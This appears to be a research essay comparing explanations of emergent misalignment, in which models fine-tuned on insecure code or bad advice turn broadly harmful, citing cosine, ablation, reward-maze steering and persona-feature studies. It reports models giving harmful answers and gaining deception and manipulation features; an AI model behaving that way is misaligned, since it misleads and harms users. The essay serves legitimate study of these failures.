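The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.07 before training and −0.73 after it. But Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and averaging removes much of the noise. If the relationship is roughly linear, −0.73 for groups of 20 corresponds to about −0.23 for single prompts, so distance would explain only about 5% of the variation in evilness between prompts. Some of the rest is noise in the scores, since the judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.60.

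Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave more harmful answers when asked to reply in a code format. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that prompts whose internal representations overlap more with those of the training prompts tend to undergo more similar changes.

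The fading alone doesn't refute a shared axis, because training might push a model along the axis more strongly in familiar contexts. Li and colleagues have better evidence against it from the misalignment directions they extracted from the trained models:

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice and the same odd tastes, written as code | −0.12 |
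| Olmo 3.1 32B | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |

The agreement in the top row is what a good-bad axis would produce, since dangerous advice and bad taste have little else in common. But the agreement disappears when the same tastes appear as code, so it depends on the format as well as on how bad the content is. The format may also hide a shared component, if a direction from a model trained on code mostly reflects a tendency to write code.

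An ablation experiment by Li and colleagues makes that explanation less convincing. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%. If both directions contained the same good-bad axis, removing either one should have lowered the rate.

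Small details of the training data can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the responses largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately.

### Reward without words for good and bad

Advice and code carry associations from a model's earlier training text. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward without those associations, using a maze built from emoji chosen to be emotionally neutral: a card index, a set square and a receipt. A small model, Qwen3-4B, moved through the maze by outputting N, E, S or W. One emoji gave a reward, another gave a penalty, and the third gave a very small penalty per step.

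After training, Han and colleagues compared the model's hidden states on routes that ended at the rewarded emoji with those on other routes, and did the same for the punished emoji. The two resulting vectors were nearly opposite. On unrelated tasks, steering with the punishment vector made the model's output gloomier and less confident. The model also refused more requests and got stuck in loops of retracting its own reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Both vectors also worked in models that had not been trained on the maze, so the training had used a direction that already existed.

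Reward can therefore engage a direction with broad effects even when nothing in the task is good or bad in itself. Han and colleagues interpret the direction as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that such an estimate differs from pleasantness, since a calm chess player can follow the state of a game without feeling much about it. The direction's cosine with the valence component of emotion vectors was 0.12, which is more than chance would produce in a space this large but far too low for the two to be the same axis. The direction more closely resembles the one Jiang and colleagues found for confidence that the current approach will succeed.

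The maze experiment also explains emergent misalignment poorly. Training on insecure code makes that code the successful answer, just as the maze made one emoji the successful destination. If the same mechanism were at work, the model should move towards the rewarded end of the axis and become more cheerful and confident, however harmful the code. The maze used rewards, whereas insecure-code training uses examples, but this difference doesn't remove the problem, because Han and colleagues found that the maze effects largely persisted when the model learned from examples.

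### An axis, a character or local spread

Another possibility is that the model learns to play a character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that misalignment training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for being an assistant. Steering single features made up to 62% of normal models' answers misaligned and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A villain has many vices but can also be clever and confident, whereas moving a model towards the bad end of a good-bad axis would tend to reduce those qualities.

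Li and colleagues reject this explanation because models instructed to be evil didn't show the same pattern with distance. The correlation averaged −0.08 across four models, compared with −0.75 after training on insecure code. But the models differed widely. Olmo's correlation was almost the same whether it was instructed or trained (−0.66 and −0.65), while Gemma's was +0.69 when instructed. An instruction to be evil also applies to every prompt, whereas a model might play a character it learned in training mainly in situations similar to those it was trained on.

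The character and local-spread explanations are therefore compatible, and together they fit the evidence better than a single axis does. The character would determine which faults appear, and similarity to the training data would affect how strongly the character appears. The harmless training that moved models the same way and the ablation that made one model worse are harder to explain with a single axis.

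Most of these experiments can't settle the matter because they give each answer one score for harm, which combines lying, cruelty and bad advice. A better experiment would train copies of a model on unrelated faults, such as insecure code, clumsy grammar and timid answers, keep the format the same, and score many qualities separately at several distances from the training data. On a single axis, the change in a quality j that the training didn't target, on prompt x, is

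change = s(x) × aⱼ

where s(x) is how strongly the training affects that prompt and aⱼ is the quality's position on the axis. The strength can fade with distance, but the proportions between qualities can't change. If cruelty rises by 10 points and dishonesty by 5 near the training data, then cruelty should rise by 4 where dishonesty rises by 2. The proportions should also be the same whichever fault the model learned:

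| Explanation | Same proportions at every distance | Same proportions for every fault |
|---|---|---|
| Single axis | Yes | Yes |
| Learned character | Yes | No |
| Local spread | No | No |

Training on insecure code might make a model act like a cruel and confident villain, while training on timid answers might make it act like a nervous assistant who is neither cruel nor confident. Training on clumsy grammar would be the most telling test. If a model became cruel after learning nothing worse than that, the result would be hard to explain without a good-bad axis. The results from training on odd tastes come closest so far, but someone who professes to love out-of-tune recorder solos may also be a familiar character, the provocateur.
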